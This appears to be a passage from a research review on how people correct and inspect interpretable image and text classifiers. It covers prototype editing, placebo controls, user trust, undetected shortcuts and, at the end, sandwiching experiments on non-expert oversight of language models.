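Deletion alone and CBDebug used the same marks from the same six people, but the text-based model scored 13.9 per cent on Waterbirds with deletion alone and 51.9 per cent with CBDebug. Whether the model improved therefore depended on how each method used the marks.

Enouen and Galhotra also tested methods that use no human marks. The better one, Learning from Failure, trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the images on which that model performs poorly. With PIP-Net, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.4 per cent on Waterbirds and 56.0 per cent on MetaShift. CBDebug scored 4.0 and 1.3 points higher. These differences are only a rough estimate of how much people's marks helped, because the algorithms differ in other ways too. Unlike the automatic method, marking lets people keep a background feature they know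 will remain reliable.

For the text-based models, a language model could supply the marks instead. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the name of each concept and told it to reject anything that was not a physical feature of the object. CBDebug then reached 58.3 per cent on Waterbirds and 87.5 per cent on MetaShift, compared with 51.9 and 89.3 per cent with people's marks. Given the spread, these results are about equal. The language model marked more concepts than people did, which made deletion alone even more harmful on Waterbirds, reducing worst-group accuracy to 2.5 per cent.

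Deciding whether a harbour is part of a bird takes only common sense, so it isn't surprising that a language model can do this. Two students reviewed each starting model, and they often disagreed about the text-based ones. Their average agreement on those was 51.4 per cent on Waterbirds and 44.8 per cent on MetaShift, compared with 97.9 and 82.4 per cent for PIP-Net, so people judged pictures more consistently than words on these tasks. However, *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) notes that users often come across prototypes that don't show any clear concept, and PIP-Net's prototypes for cats and dogs were more muddled than those for birds.

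A mark can also apply too broadly. CBDebug treats a marked concept as irrelevant to the whole task, but snow might be misleading evidence for the class "wolf" and good evidence for the class "winter". Bontempelli and colleagues instead let users forbid a concept for one class only.

### Editing prototypes in real time

Retraining also makes people wait before they can check a correction. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it by working out in advance which other versions of the model would be nearly as good. Their tool, Proto-RSet, keeps the prototypes fixed and varies only the weights that connect them to classes. If w* is the best set of weights, the training error of any other set w is approximately

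L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is a matrix that records how quickly the error rises as the weights change. All the sets of weights with an acceptable error form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around w*. To remove a prototype, the tool takes the slice of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero, which takes seconds at most.

In an invented example with two prototypes that often appear together, the best weights are 2 and 1, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to zero while keeping the second at 1 raises the error by 2. If the second weight is also raised to 2.6, the error rises by only 0.72. The tool makes such adjustments automatically, and if no acceptable version exists without the prototype, it reports this to the user.

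To test the tool with lay people, the researchers added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, then trained a classifier on these and 100 other species. They judged 27 of the classifier's 1,509 prototypes clearly faulty because these focused entirely on a square. They then asked people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to remove the prototypes that showed squares.

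Fifty-one people finished the task, but the researchers rejected 20 of them (39 per cent) for finding no more than two of the 27 or for removing more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. The results therefore exclude people who did the task poorly, whether from carelessness or confusion, and describe only the remaining 31. Four people earned a bonus for finding and correcting all the errors within 30 minutes.

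On average, the 31 participants each took 33.6 minutes, little more than a second per prototype, and removed 80.8 prototypes, so at least two thirds of the removals were outside the group of 27. Some of these prototypes probably showed a square along with part of a bird, but others may have been removed by mistake, and the rejection rule couldn't detect mistakes on photographs that contained a square.

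The researchers then applied each person's removals with four methods and measured accuracy on photographs without squares:

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion alone | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Deletion, then retraining of the final weights | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

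Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and much more predictable. ProtoPDebug had slightly better average accuracy, but it made some participants' models far less accurate and didn't reliably carry out participants' instructions. For one participant who had found all 27 faulty prototypes, the model from ProtoPDebug still had 21 that focused mostly on squares. The model from Proto-RSet had seven, all of which the participant had failed to mark.

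The study shows that lay people can remove prototypes quickly without doing much damage, but their corrections didn't make the classifier more accurate. The test photographs had no squares, so prototypes of squares would have had little to detect. To measure the benefit, the researchers would have had to test the model on birds with the wrong square beside them. Proto-RSet also evaluates its alternatives by their error on the training images, where squares still predict the species, so it may shift weight from a deleted prototype to a faulty one that the user overlooked.

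The tool's warnings need careful interpretation for the same reason. The researchers, who weren't skin specialists, removed nine of a skin cancer classifier's 21 prototypes, and accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. They wanted to remove a tenth prototype that also seemed faulty, but the tool warned that this would lower accuracy too much. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. The warning was correct, but it doesn't mean that the prototype was medically sound. A classifier that depends this heavily on a suspicious feature may need better training data.

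### Shortcuts that somebody had planted

In these experiments the researchers knew the shortcut before participants looked for it, and their instructions revealed much of it. Donnelly and colleagues told people to look for colour patches. Enouen and Galhotra explained shortcuts with the example of wolves and snow, asked people to mark anything that didn't focus on the animal, and said they had added some potentially misleading concepts to the list. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave participants only ten concepts to consider and suggested deleting those unrelated to the class.

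People therefore had to recognise a shortcut on a list, which is much easier than noticing one that nobody has mentioned. Like HEPHA's menu of objects, a text-based model's list can omit the concept that matters, such as a hospital's logo on an X-ray. Prototypes come from the images, so they don't depend on a fixed vocabulary, and they sometimes reveal shortcuts that the researchers didn't plant. In the experiment with coloured squares on five bird species, Bontempelli and colleagues found that after ProtoPDebug had removed the squares, the network occasionally began relying on the water in the photographs, which wasn't on the list of forbidden concepts.

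## Whether feeling in control matches having control

ProtoPDebug did not reliably remove the prototypes that people marked as faulty, but a questionnaire given right after the marking could still have recorded a strong feeling of control. Many correction studies ask people how much control, effort or trust they felt, partly because the answers help predict whether people will use a tool. To test how informative these answers are, researchers have run experiments in which people's feedback has no effect, or in which only the amount of control varies.

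### What people are rating

People who say "I felt in control" can mean different things. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) asked people who had browsed a social media feed to rate that statement and its opposite, that the feed resulted from forces they couldn't control. After the second scale was reversed, the correlation between the ratings was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement, which suggests that the two statements didn't measure the same feeling. The researchers suggest that people who left the controls alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while people who used the controls may have meant that they had changed it. A user of a rule editor could likewise feel in control because the editor is available, because an edit was applied, or because the classifier improved.

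People's ratings of effort depend on their expectations as well as on the work they do. *The Illusion of Performance* (2024) cites experiments by Kosch and colleagues in which a support feature that did nothing made people think they performed better and lowered their workload ratings. HEPHA's participants reported slightly less effort with the editor than without it, but believing that the editor helped could have lowered their ratings even if it didn't reduce their effort.

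A study has to compare trust ratings with accuracy, because high trust is desirable only if the system is accurate enough to justify it. The ratings are the most direct evidence of whether people like a tool, but they are weak evidence about the classifier because most participants see it work on only a few dozen examples.

### Correcting a face detector that never learned

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan told 153 online workers that they were reviewing a program that finds human faces in photographs, but the researchers had prepared all the outputs by hand. Each person saw three rounds of 30 photographs. The outputs for 18 of the 90 had an error, either a missed face or a box around something other than a face.

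About half the participants corrected the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the program would learn from these corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The others only marked the program's result for each photograph as right or wrong, and believed their answers went to the researchers. In both groups, the program's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds for some people, stayed at 80 for others, and fell from 90 to 70 for the rest.

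People who made corrections trusted the program less than people who did not, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation. The people who made corrections also estimated the program's accuracy as lower, although everyone saw the same total number of errors. The researchers had expected people to trust a program that improved after their corrections and to distrust one that did not. Earlier research on human teams had found this pattern with leaders who considered or ignored their members' input.

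Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have to repair them, since a photograph the classifier got right needs only a glance. Participants may also have resented the extra work. It is less likely that they noticed more errors, because both groups had to judge every photograph and the researchers excluded the few people who judged badly.

People who made corrections also rated their agreement with the statement that the program correctly used the information they entered. Those who saw accuracy rise agreed more than those who saw it stay the same, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. The program had used nobody's corrections, so a scripted improvement was enough to persuade people that their work had caused it. A real classifier could create the same impression if its developers happened to release an update just after people made corrections.

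The two groups in this experiment differed both in what they did and in whether they expected their answers to update the program. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these factors by adding people who corrected boxes without expecting an update and people who expected an update but only marked photographs right or wrong. The new analysis covered 107 people, including some from the first experiment, and the program was always 80 per cent accurate. Expecting an update made no significant difference to any rating. Correcting boxes made people think that the program had changed for the worse, but its effect on their estimates of accuracy just missed significance.

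The effect on trust did not hold up either. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that feedback lowered trust, but their test of the three trust questions found no significant effect. Those questions also cover different things, namely whether the system performs reliably, whether its outputs match those of a highly competent person, and whether it is easy to follow. Participants could rate a program as easy to follow even if it missed half the faces. The evidence that feedback lowers trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

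Two further experiments in the 2026 paper used a text classifier, which sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. The first had 144 online workers review the classifier, and the second had 94 university students do so. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the class and rated the words, and some also replaced words on the list. These differences did not affect participants' trust in the classifier or their estimates of its accuracy. In both experiments, participants on average thought the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent.

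Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that choosing important words feels like teaching the system one's own way of thinking, while moving a box feels like correcting the system's mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not vary how subjective the task was, and the two systems also differed in that only the text system displayed reasons. People who gave no feedback also thought the text classifier was improving, so a feeling of having taught it cannot explain that impression.

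### Being shown a fault with no way to fix it

Rule editors and concept models both display reasons and accept corrections. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested these two features separately in two experiments, each with 180 online workers. Every worker reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Half saw the three words that had influenced each prediction. In each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the class, and a third named the three words that the classifier should use. The researchers told people who gave feedback that the classifier would learn from it afterwards, so nobody saw an updated version.

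In the first experiment the classifier was 76.5 per cent accurate. People who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted it more, while people who saw explanations were more frustrated and trusted it less. The worst combination was seeing explanations without being able to correct the classifier. When participants gave reasons for their frustration ratings, 81 per cent of those who had seen explanations said the classifier was not good enough, compared with 26 per cent of the others. The explanations exposed reasoning that people disagreed with. More than three quarters of the words that participants chose were not among the classifier's top three.

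In the second experiment, where the classifier was 94.4 per cent accurate, neither asking people to name words nor showing them the classifier's own words affected frustration. Trust was lower when people were asked to name words without seeing the classifier's words than when they did neither. HEPHA avoids that combination by showing people a rule before they edit it.

Feedback thus raised trust in a weak email classifier but lowered it in a face detector that was about as accurate. The timing of the questions may explain the difference. When Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people whether they would trust the classifier with future emails, those people expected it to learn from their feedback. The users of the face detector had already seen two supposed updates and were still finding errors. The two studies' results for perceived accuracy are closer. People who named words for the weak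 email classifier trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but rated its accuracy lower.

After the sessions, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback and measured the change it would have produced. This can be compared with the change participants expected, which they rated from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The expected change is averaged over all participants, including those who gave no feedback.

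| Classifier | Accuracy before | After class corrections | After word choices | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% | 5.2 |
| Strong | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% | 5.0 |

People expected almost the same improvement in both classifiers, but the word choices added 9.7 points to the weak one and 1.4 to the strong one, which had less room to improve. The gap is narrower as a share of errors, since the word choices removed 41 per cent of the weak classifier's errors and 25 per cent of the strong one's.

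People who gave no feedback made a clearer mistake. The researchers showed participants an email that the weak classifier had mislabelled and asked how it would label the same email now. Of those who had given feedback, 82 per cent expected the right answer, which was reasonable if they thought they had taught it, but so did 53 per cent of those who had given none. Some of the people who gave no feedback explained that the program would learn from its own mistakes, and only 13 per cent of them all pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. If half of all users expect a classifier to correct itself, their optimism after an edit is poor evidence that the edit worked.

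### Controls that do nothing

Sterz and colleagues' "pseudo-options" are similar to what social media research usually calls placebo controls. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) built an experimental feed with some control settings that worked and others that behaved randomly. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, users often blamed themselves, even if the control was random.

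That reaction matters for oversight because a person who assumes they misused a control has no reason to report it as broken. A HEPHA user who deletes a predicate and sees it return after the next round of learning might conclude that they clicked the wrong block.

The effect on satisfaction now looks much smaller than it first did. Hsu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 762 people from a random sample of US households. Each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a slider that looked identical but only shuffled the posts, and some had no control. Another group had a button that swapped the first two threads, to test whether people simply enjoy clicking something and seeing it react.

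In the original experiment, a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new one, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Only 28 per cent of the people with the shuffling slider used it, which would dilute any effect limited to users. But in follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, about 60 per cent used a slider, and average satisfaction was still about the same with the working slider as with none.

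Hsu and colleagues found a slight effect among people who moved a slider. Using the one that shuffled posts randomly raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. The swap button had no clear effect, so people seem to have responded to what they expected the slider to do. The researchers point out that the original feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving a slider, even a random one, was the only way to see more, so part of the supposed placebo effect may have been a real benefit.

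*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted, so people may be less prone to illusions of control than psychologists once thought. This may not hold for rule editing, because lottery players know that all tickets are alike, while someone who deletes "has bush" from a rule has good reason to expect an effect and usually can't check the next thousand photographs for one.

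### Accepting a model because it can be adjusted

A small amount of real control can change what people do as well as how they feel. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied why people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer their own judgement, even when it is worse. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real students had ranked on a mathematics test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers offered a statistical model and told everyone that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

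One group had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own. A second group could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points if they chose the model, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. A fourth saw the predictions and could use them as they liked. People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its predictions, and they made better predictions as a result.

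People often make a model's predictions worse when they adjust them, so the benefit of allowing adjustments comes from more people using the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that people's own predictions are off by an average of 25 points, the model's are off by 17.5, and adjustments raise the model's error to 19. If 30 per cent of people use the model when they can't adjust it, and the rest rely on their own predictions, the average error is 22.75 points. If 70 per cent use it when they can adjust it, the average error is 20.8 points.

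In a second experiment, how much people could adjust the model's predictions made little difference to how many chose to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the predictions were more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. Those with tight limits on their adjustments were about as satisfied as those with none. Acceptance and satisfaction are therefore poor measures of how much control a person has.

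These adjustments each corrected a single case. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the finding that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can slightly change its output. Letting them influence the algorithm's design helped much less. Rule editing is closer to influencing the design, so the gain in acceptance may not carry over to it, however useful the edits are.

### Engaged users and complacent ones

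One argument for giving people a feeling of control is that it keeps them involved. A person who abandons a classifier will not correct it, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did better because they kept using a model that outperformed them. People also want to be involved. Participants in the two email experiments rated the importance of being able to give feedback at 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7, whichever version they had used. Distrust can also be harmful. Honeycutt and colleagues cite train operators who switched off alarms they did not trust, after which accidents increased.

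It is less certain that involvement makes people better at noticing errors. Participants who corrected boxes gave the face detector lower estimates after seeing the same number of errors, which is evidence that they judged it more harshly, not that they were better at detecting errors. A sceptical user may well check more carefully, though.

The opposing argument is that people who feel in control stop checking. Several findings make this plausible. People believed their corrections had caused an improvement that was actually scripted, blamed themselves when a random control didn't work as expected, and thought more highly of a model because they could adjust it. In the blackjack study, players agreed with the model more often on moves where they had changed a concept, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

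However, none of these experiments showed that anyone stopped checking. In the face detector and email studies, participants had to answer every item. A direct test would make checking optional and give half the users of a rule editor a working "ban" button and the other half a button that does nothing. It would then count how many planted errors each group found.

Until somebody runs such a test, the case for giving users a feeling of control is strongest where the model already performs better than they do and they only need a reason to accept it. But if a classifier relies on a shortcut, letting people override a few predictions might make them more willing to use it without removing the shortcut.

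### Felt benefit beside measured benefit

The correction studies rarely measured perceived control and its effect on the same scale, so the table uses what each one recorded: preferences, ratings or, for blackjack, how often people agreed with the model. Participants may have overstated their preferences for HEPHA and Agile Deliberation to be polite to the researchers.

| Study and comparison | Felt benefit | Measured benefit |
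|---|---|---|
| HEPHA, with and without editing | 14 of 16 found the full version the most helpful of three tools | About 9 points more accurate, with no significance test |
| Comment filters, rules and labels | None: rules were more demanding and frustrating | No significant difference in accuracy |
| EluciDebug, with and without editing | No sign of a difference in workload | F1 higher by 0.08 with the short word list, lower by 0.07 with all words |
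| Agile Deliberation and manual search | Less effort, and all nine preferred it | 3 points more gain in F1 on one category, but less gain with two other models |
| Boats and aeroplanes, clicks and outlines | 12 of 16 preferred clicks | 1.2 points more accurate at best, and 2 seconds faster per image |
| Blackjack, moves with and without a changed concept | Agreement with the model of 87% and 77% | No significant gain in correct moves |
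| Weak email classifier, with and without feedback | Less frustration and more trust | 7.1 to 9.7 points more accurate once the researchers applied the feedback |
| Strong email classifier, with and without feedback | No difference in frustration | 0.7 to 1.4 points more accurate once the researchers applied the feedback |
| Face detector (2020), with and without corrections | None: less trust and lower estimates of accuracy | None possible, because the corrections had no effect |

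## What non-experts miss when they inspect a model

People have to notice a fault before they can correct it, but in most of the correction studies, researchers planted a fault and told participants what kind to look for. Other researchers have tested whether people notice that something is wrong. The best-known of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used the models and explanation methods of that time, but studies from 2025 and 2026 have partly confirmed their results.

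### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to review a classifier that sorts dogs by breed. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some versions of the classifier were normal, while others relied on a shortcut that the researchers had added to the training photographs. The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants about possible shortcuts.

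Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw a heat map of the influential pixels, a chart of how much the prediction depended on named concepts, or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
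| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept chart | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept chart rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning. The median ratings from unwarned people with a heat map or concept chart are slightly more encouraging, at one point lower for the faulty model than for the normal one. But a rating of 3 indicates doubt, which alone may not keep a faulty classifier out of use.

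Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on X-rays in which a hospital's tag revealed the correct answer. When they left the tag off the concept chart, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty model's concept scores from a normal model's. Heat maps often highlighted the tag even when a model didn't use it.

A recent experiment suggests that people may not object to a shortcut even when it is in plain sight. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), Müller and Klausing showed 59 novices a simulated system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Five other images accompanied each decision, supposedly because the system processed them in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original scene, this implied that the system was using the background. A training video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean that the system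 would fail on other images. They rated its performance from 0 to 100:

| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Person's distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rightly preferred a system that kept track of distance, direction and action. They should also have preferred one that ignored the background, but only five of the 59 rated it at least five points higher. Fourteen preferred a constant background by that margin, and the other 40 rated the two less than five points apart. When the distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, so they rewarded the pattern that a shortcut would produce.

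Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced the hard question of what the system was using with the easier one of whether each feature mattered for danger, and ignored the background because it didn't. Some may have noticed the repetition without thinking it should lower their rating of overall performance.

People can also mistake a strength for a fault. In an earlier experiment with 33 people, Müller (2025, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*) found that participants gave lower ratings when the accompanying images showed various actions on the tracks than when they all showed the same action as the original. Yet a system that recognises danger whatever the person on the tracks is doing may well be better.

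### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest set of experiments on visual explanations, with 19 studies of 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with an explanation of the classifier's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

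| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (matching image patches) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (decision tree of patches) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs the classifier got right. When the classifier was wrong, people picked the right class only 26.4 per cent of the time with GradCAM and 32.0 per cent with BagNet.

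Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. But they had no comparison group without explanations, because people who saw neither an explanation nor a class name would have had nothing to judge. The results therefore show that the explanations often failed to expose errors, but not that they caused people to believe the wrong predictions.

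Bogani and colleagues did include such a comparison, and their results are more favourable to explanations. On emails that the model had misclassified, people who saw only the predicted class answered correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for people who also saw the concepts (p = 0.047). Readable concepts can therefore help people catch errors, at least with six concepts and a familiar kind of text. The researchers found no significant difference for sparrows.

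In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people judged systems that detect defects in products. Only 3.1 per cent of responses to the concept-based system were "misleading", meaning that the person found the explanation helpful but misjudged whether the prediction was right. This figure looks much better than it is because it is a share of all responses, whereas Kim and colleagues report shares of wrong predictions. For example, if a system is wrong about 5 per cent of products and people believe 60 per cent of those errors, the misleading share is only 3 per cent.

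People may misplace their belief partly because they don't examine what an explanation contains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. People could react to rules the same way. A reader will probably agree with "A conference room has a table" because it is true of most conference rooms. To find the fault, the reader has to think of other rooms that have tables, such as kitchens.

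### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistake

People who had edited a decision tree in the CoExplain experiment could predict its output well. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that people who can predict a model's output don't necessarily notice its mistakes. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction. The predictions were almost always the same across these versions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

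In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million in total, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the cause of the error. The second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

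The other two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. Participants shown the formula corrected the error better than in the earlier experiments when they made their own estimate before seeing the model. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A rule editor could likewise ask for the user's own answer first and mark unusual images. But marking would do little against shortcuts, because a picture of a rainforest with a bush in it is not unusual.

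Most image classifiers give people far more to read than a formula with two features. ProtoTree's bird model has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions. Participants still did poorly, even though they understood how decision trees work and answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple example tree correctly. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overloading participants. The original concept bottleneck model for birds had 112 concepts, and checking each for five seconds would take more than nine minutes per photograph.

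### When "yellow breast" means yellow flowers

Even a person who checks every concept can be misled by the names. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), for example, lists "yellow breast" among the concepts of a bird classifier. The network learns to reproduce the labels for this concept, but ordinary training does not force it to use the part of the image that shows the breast.

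Suppose, as an invented example, that most of the yellow-breasted birds in the training photographs were sitting among yellow flowers. The network might then learn to detect the flowers:

| Photograph | Yellow breast | Yellow flowers | Model's value for "yellow breast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow warbler among flowers | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| Yellow warbler on a bare branch | Yes | No | 0.20 |
| Grey catbird among flowers | No | Yes | 0.90 |
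| Grey catbird on a bare branch | No | No | 0.05 |

A user who reads that a yellow breast counts as evidence for a yellow warbler will approve the rule, because yellow warblers do have yellow breasts. In HEPHA, the user might lock a clause containing this predicate, which would protect the shortcut. Correcting the value for the catbird among flowers would fix only that photograph. Deleting "yellow breast" would remove the shortcut, but the user would see no reason to do so from the list of concepts. The first and last photographs don't reveal the problem either. To notice it, the user has to see a bird whose breast and surroundings don't match, and such birds are rare if the photographs resemble the training set.

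*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) defines this problem in terms of a concept's local region, the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. For "striped breast", that region is the bird's breast. A model respects locality if it predicts each concept from its local region alone. Labels assigned to whole species work against this because, as Bogani and colleagues point out, a bird photographed from behind may still be labeled "striped breast". The network can reproduce that label only by using something other than the breast. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes an attempt to tie each concept to the relevant part of the image.

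Showing people images along with the names would make such mismatches easier to find. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, participants judged the text-based model's concepts by name, so they would have accepted "yellow breast". For PIP-Net, they saw the ten image patches that best matched each concept, and a row of flowers would have stood out. But people can misread patches too. When Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how similar ProtoTree's patches were to the matching parts of a photograph, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06.

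### Thresholds and the knowledge to set them

Numbers are even harder for non-experts to judge. After a tutorial on glaucoma, a non-expert can confirm that a higher ratio of cup area to disc area suggests the disease, as RAPID's rule assumes, but can't tell whether the rule's cut-off, 0.3089, should be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5.

A sensible-looking correction could easily make the rule worse, even if the edited rule reads as well as the original. If the cup and disc are both circles, an area ratio of 0.31 corresponds to a diameter ratio of 0.56, because area grows with the square of the diameter. A user who finds a cut-off of 0.56 for diameters and enters it as an area ratio will make the rule miss every eye with a diameter ratio between 0.56 and 0.75.

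Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding whether a feature is a shortcut ultimately requires domain expertise. A tutorial can give non-experts some of that expertise, as it did for HEPHA's users. General advice may not be enough. Müller and Klausing's participants had been warned about too much similarity, using pictures of dogs as an example, but most did not apply the warning to railway scenes.

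Experts can also contribute by labelling a holdout set. Once an eye doctor has labelled 200 images, any number of non-experts can use them to test their edits without understanding glaucoma. This still requires an expert, but to label the images rather than edit the rule. If non-experts do both, they can introduce the same misconception into the rule and the labels, and the rule will score well because of it.

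Expert labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. The two cut-offs, 0.31 and 0.35, give different results only for eyes with a ratio between them, so if the holdout set contains four such eyes, the comparison rests on four labels. Finding out that a rule depends on one hospital's camera requires someone to suspect the camera and collect images from elsewhere, which again takes knowledge of the field.

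A program can also suggest edits. CoExplain bases its suggestions on the training data, so they can improve a cut-off but may also reintroduce a shortcut that the data supports. A language model can add knowledge from outside the data. GPT-3.5 identified irrelevant concepts about as usefully as students did, but it was given only the concepts' names, so it too would have approved "yellow breast".

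### Sandwiching

Whether non-experts can supervise a system that knows more than they do is also a central question in AI safety. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to make the model do a task reliably, without help from experts or their writings. Once the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded, they stop, and the experts judge the result and compare it with what careful expert supervision would have achieved. A method that works in this setting might also work for future systems that no expert can check.

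Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they could consult for only five minutes. They could question a chatbot that often made mistakes.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
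| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but the experiment differed from Cotra's design in important ways. Participants could talk to the model but not change it, and stored answers replaced expert judges. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. The results come from only eight people, because the researchers excluded two who outscored the model on their own. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and even the exam answers the group was most confident in were right only 81 per cent of the time.

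A larger experiment did not reproduce the advantage. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Talking to a chatbot from 2023 raised their accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by accepting all its answers. Reading arguments for both possible answers first did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it helped when the chatbot was wrong. In a second study, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

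Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right after longer conversations with the chatbot. The researchers suggest that participants may have gained partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy helps only if people can answer questions that the model gets wrong, and today's models get far more questions right than those of 2022. People without domain knowledge who correct a bird or eye classifier are similarly unlikely to know the right answer when the model is wrong.

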